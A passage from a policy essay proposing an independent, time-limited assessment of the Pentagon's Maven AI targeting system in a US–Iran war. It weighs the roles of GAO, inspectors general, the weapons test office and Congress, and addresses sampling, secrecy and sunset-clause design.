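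The office has since recovered a little, to 45 authorized civilian posts in January 2026, according to GAO. (GAO's list adds up to only 89 before the cut, so the counts don't quite match.) For comparison, McMullen puts the Survey's staff at about 300 civilians and 850 military personnel.

Hegseth justified the order by saying the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that weapons might reach troops faster but feared the loss of independent oversight.

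The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programs had ended or merged, so the drop is weaker evidence of lost capacity than it looks. The remaining staff's accounts are more worrying. They told GAO that they had taken on more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They were also concerned that the armed services could use a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid some testing. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch that route more closely, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). But in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs were on its oversight list, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

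GAO is the best candidate to hold the records and draw the sample. It works for Congress, and its reviews of the Patriot and of the 1991 air campaign show that it can find flaws in official claims about weapons. But it cannot make the Pentagon act. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations from December. This limit matters less for an assessment than for a reform, because GAO could publish the 68.5 percent figure even if the Pentagon disagreed with it.

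Inspectors general already have a duty to oversee the Iran war. Federal law requires a lead inspector general for any overseas contingency operation that lasts more than 60 days (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war*). Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, became the lead for the Iran war on May 12. He must prepare a joint oversight plan and report to Congress every quarter (USAID OIG, 2026, *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury*).

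Moring's first report has chapters on the mission and its cost, American losses, and diplomatic and economic activity, but none on what the strikes achieved. His office could examine those results. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) announced a review of how another command picks its targets, and the office's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) revisits its earlier advice on AI. A similar review of Central Command would be an obvious next step. But Moring works inside the department he oversees, so he is better placed to get inspectors access than to decide whether Maven keeps its role.

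Only Congress can write the charter, pay for the work and set an expiry date. It has tried to protect the test office, and the defense authorization law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Warren and Norcross say this isn't happening. GAO could keep the records and choose the strikes, the inspectors general could secure access, and a rebuilt test office could set the measures and run the trial. None of them has a thousand people to spare, so Congress would also need to hire temporary staff, as the Survey did.

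### Closed borders, secrets and a war without an end

Iran will not admit American inspectors, so they could not visit the 400 sites in this war. They should still draw the full sample, because replacing an unreachable site with a more convenient one would bring back the problem of selective visits. Suppose inspectors in some future war reached 300 of their 400 sites and found 205 successes. Counting the 100 missing strikes first as failures and then as successes would put the success rate between 51 and 76 percent, before any sampling error. This range is wide because it assumes nothing about the missing strikes.

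For Iran, analysts would have to judge the sampled sites from raw satellite images and residents' accounts, without seeing Maven's labels. They could make the same mistakes as Maven, since a good decoy also fools people. The results would show how often careful analysts disagreed with the software, which is less informative than a true success rate but far more informative than what the public has now.

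Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a published list of the system's weaknesses would help the next enemy. An assessor can usually publish rates and keep the technical causes classified. The law already requires the test office to produce an unclassified version of its annual report for Congress. When the office moved some findings into a restricted edition, members of Congress objected, and the office dropped the practice a year later (Breaking Defense, 2023).

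The office has since reduced public access to its work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, refers to "timely, rigorous, and independent evaluations." By the end of July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The watchdog group POGO had kept copies and put them online. But outsiders can preserve only what has already been released, so the charter should set a publication date for the assessment and name who can approve cuts to it.

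Maven is worth assessing even if its software is soon replaced, because a new system may draw on the same database that mislabeled the Minab school. Supporters of Maven could also say that the software will have changed completely by the time anyone finishes. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a successor of sorts, which the Pentagon is already working on. The pace of change is a good reason to hurry, and assessors can work fast. The Survey dated its European summary less than five months after Germany surrendered, and GAO audited the test office between January and June 2026. McMullen recommends organizing a survey team that includes civilians before a war begins, which would save more time than any shortcut afterward.

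Human skills may disappear before the software does. If officers stop practicing with the older tools, the people in a comparative trial will do badly for that reason alone, making Maven look better than it should. The threat to let Maven's role lapse would also become empty, because no one could take over. The Pentagon may not know how close it is to this point. It shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 with little study of the effects, according to Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026). Keeping at least one staff in regular practice without AI would cost money every year, but it would also give commanders a fallback if an enemy disabled the software.

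The AAF's deadline depended on the war ending, and the war with Iran has no agreed end. The two sides reached a ceasefire on April 7 and signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17. The inspector general found that hostilities were continuing at the end of June, while administration officials, according to KGUN 9, maintained that hostilities had already concluded. If Maven's role lapsed six months "after the war," the Pentagon could argue for years about when the six months began. The inspectors general's 60-day rule avoids that argument because the 60 days start when the operation does. Congress could likewise have Maven's targeting role expire, say, 18 months after its first use in a campaign, whether or not the fighting has stopped.
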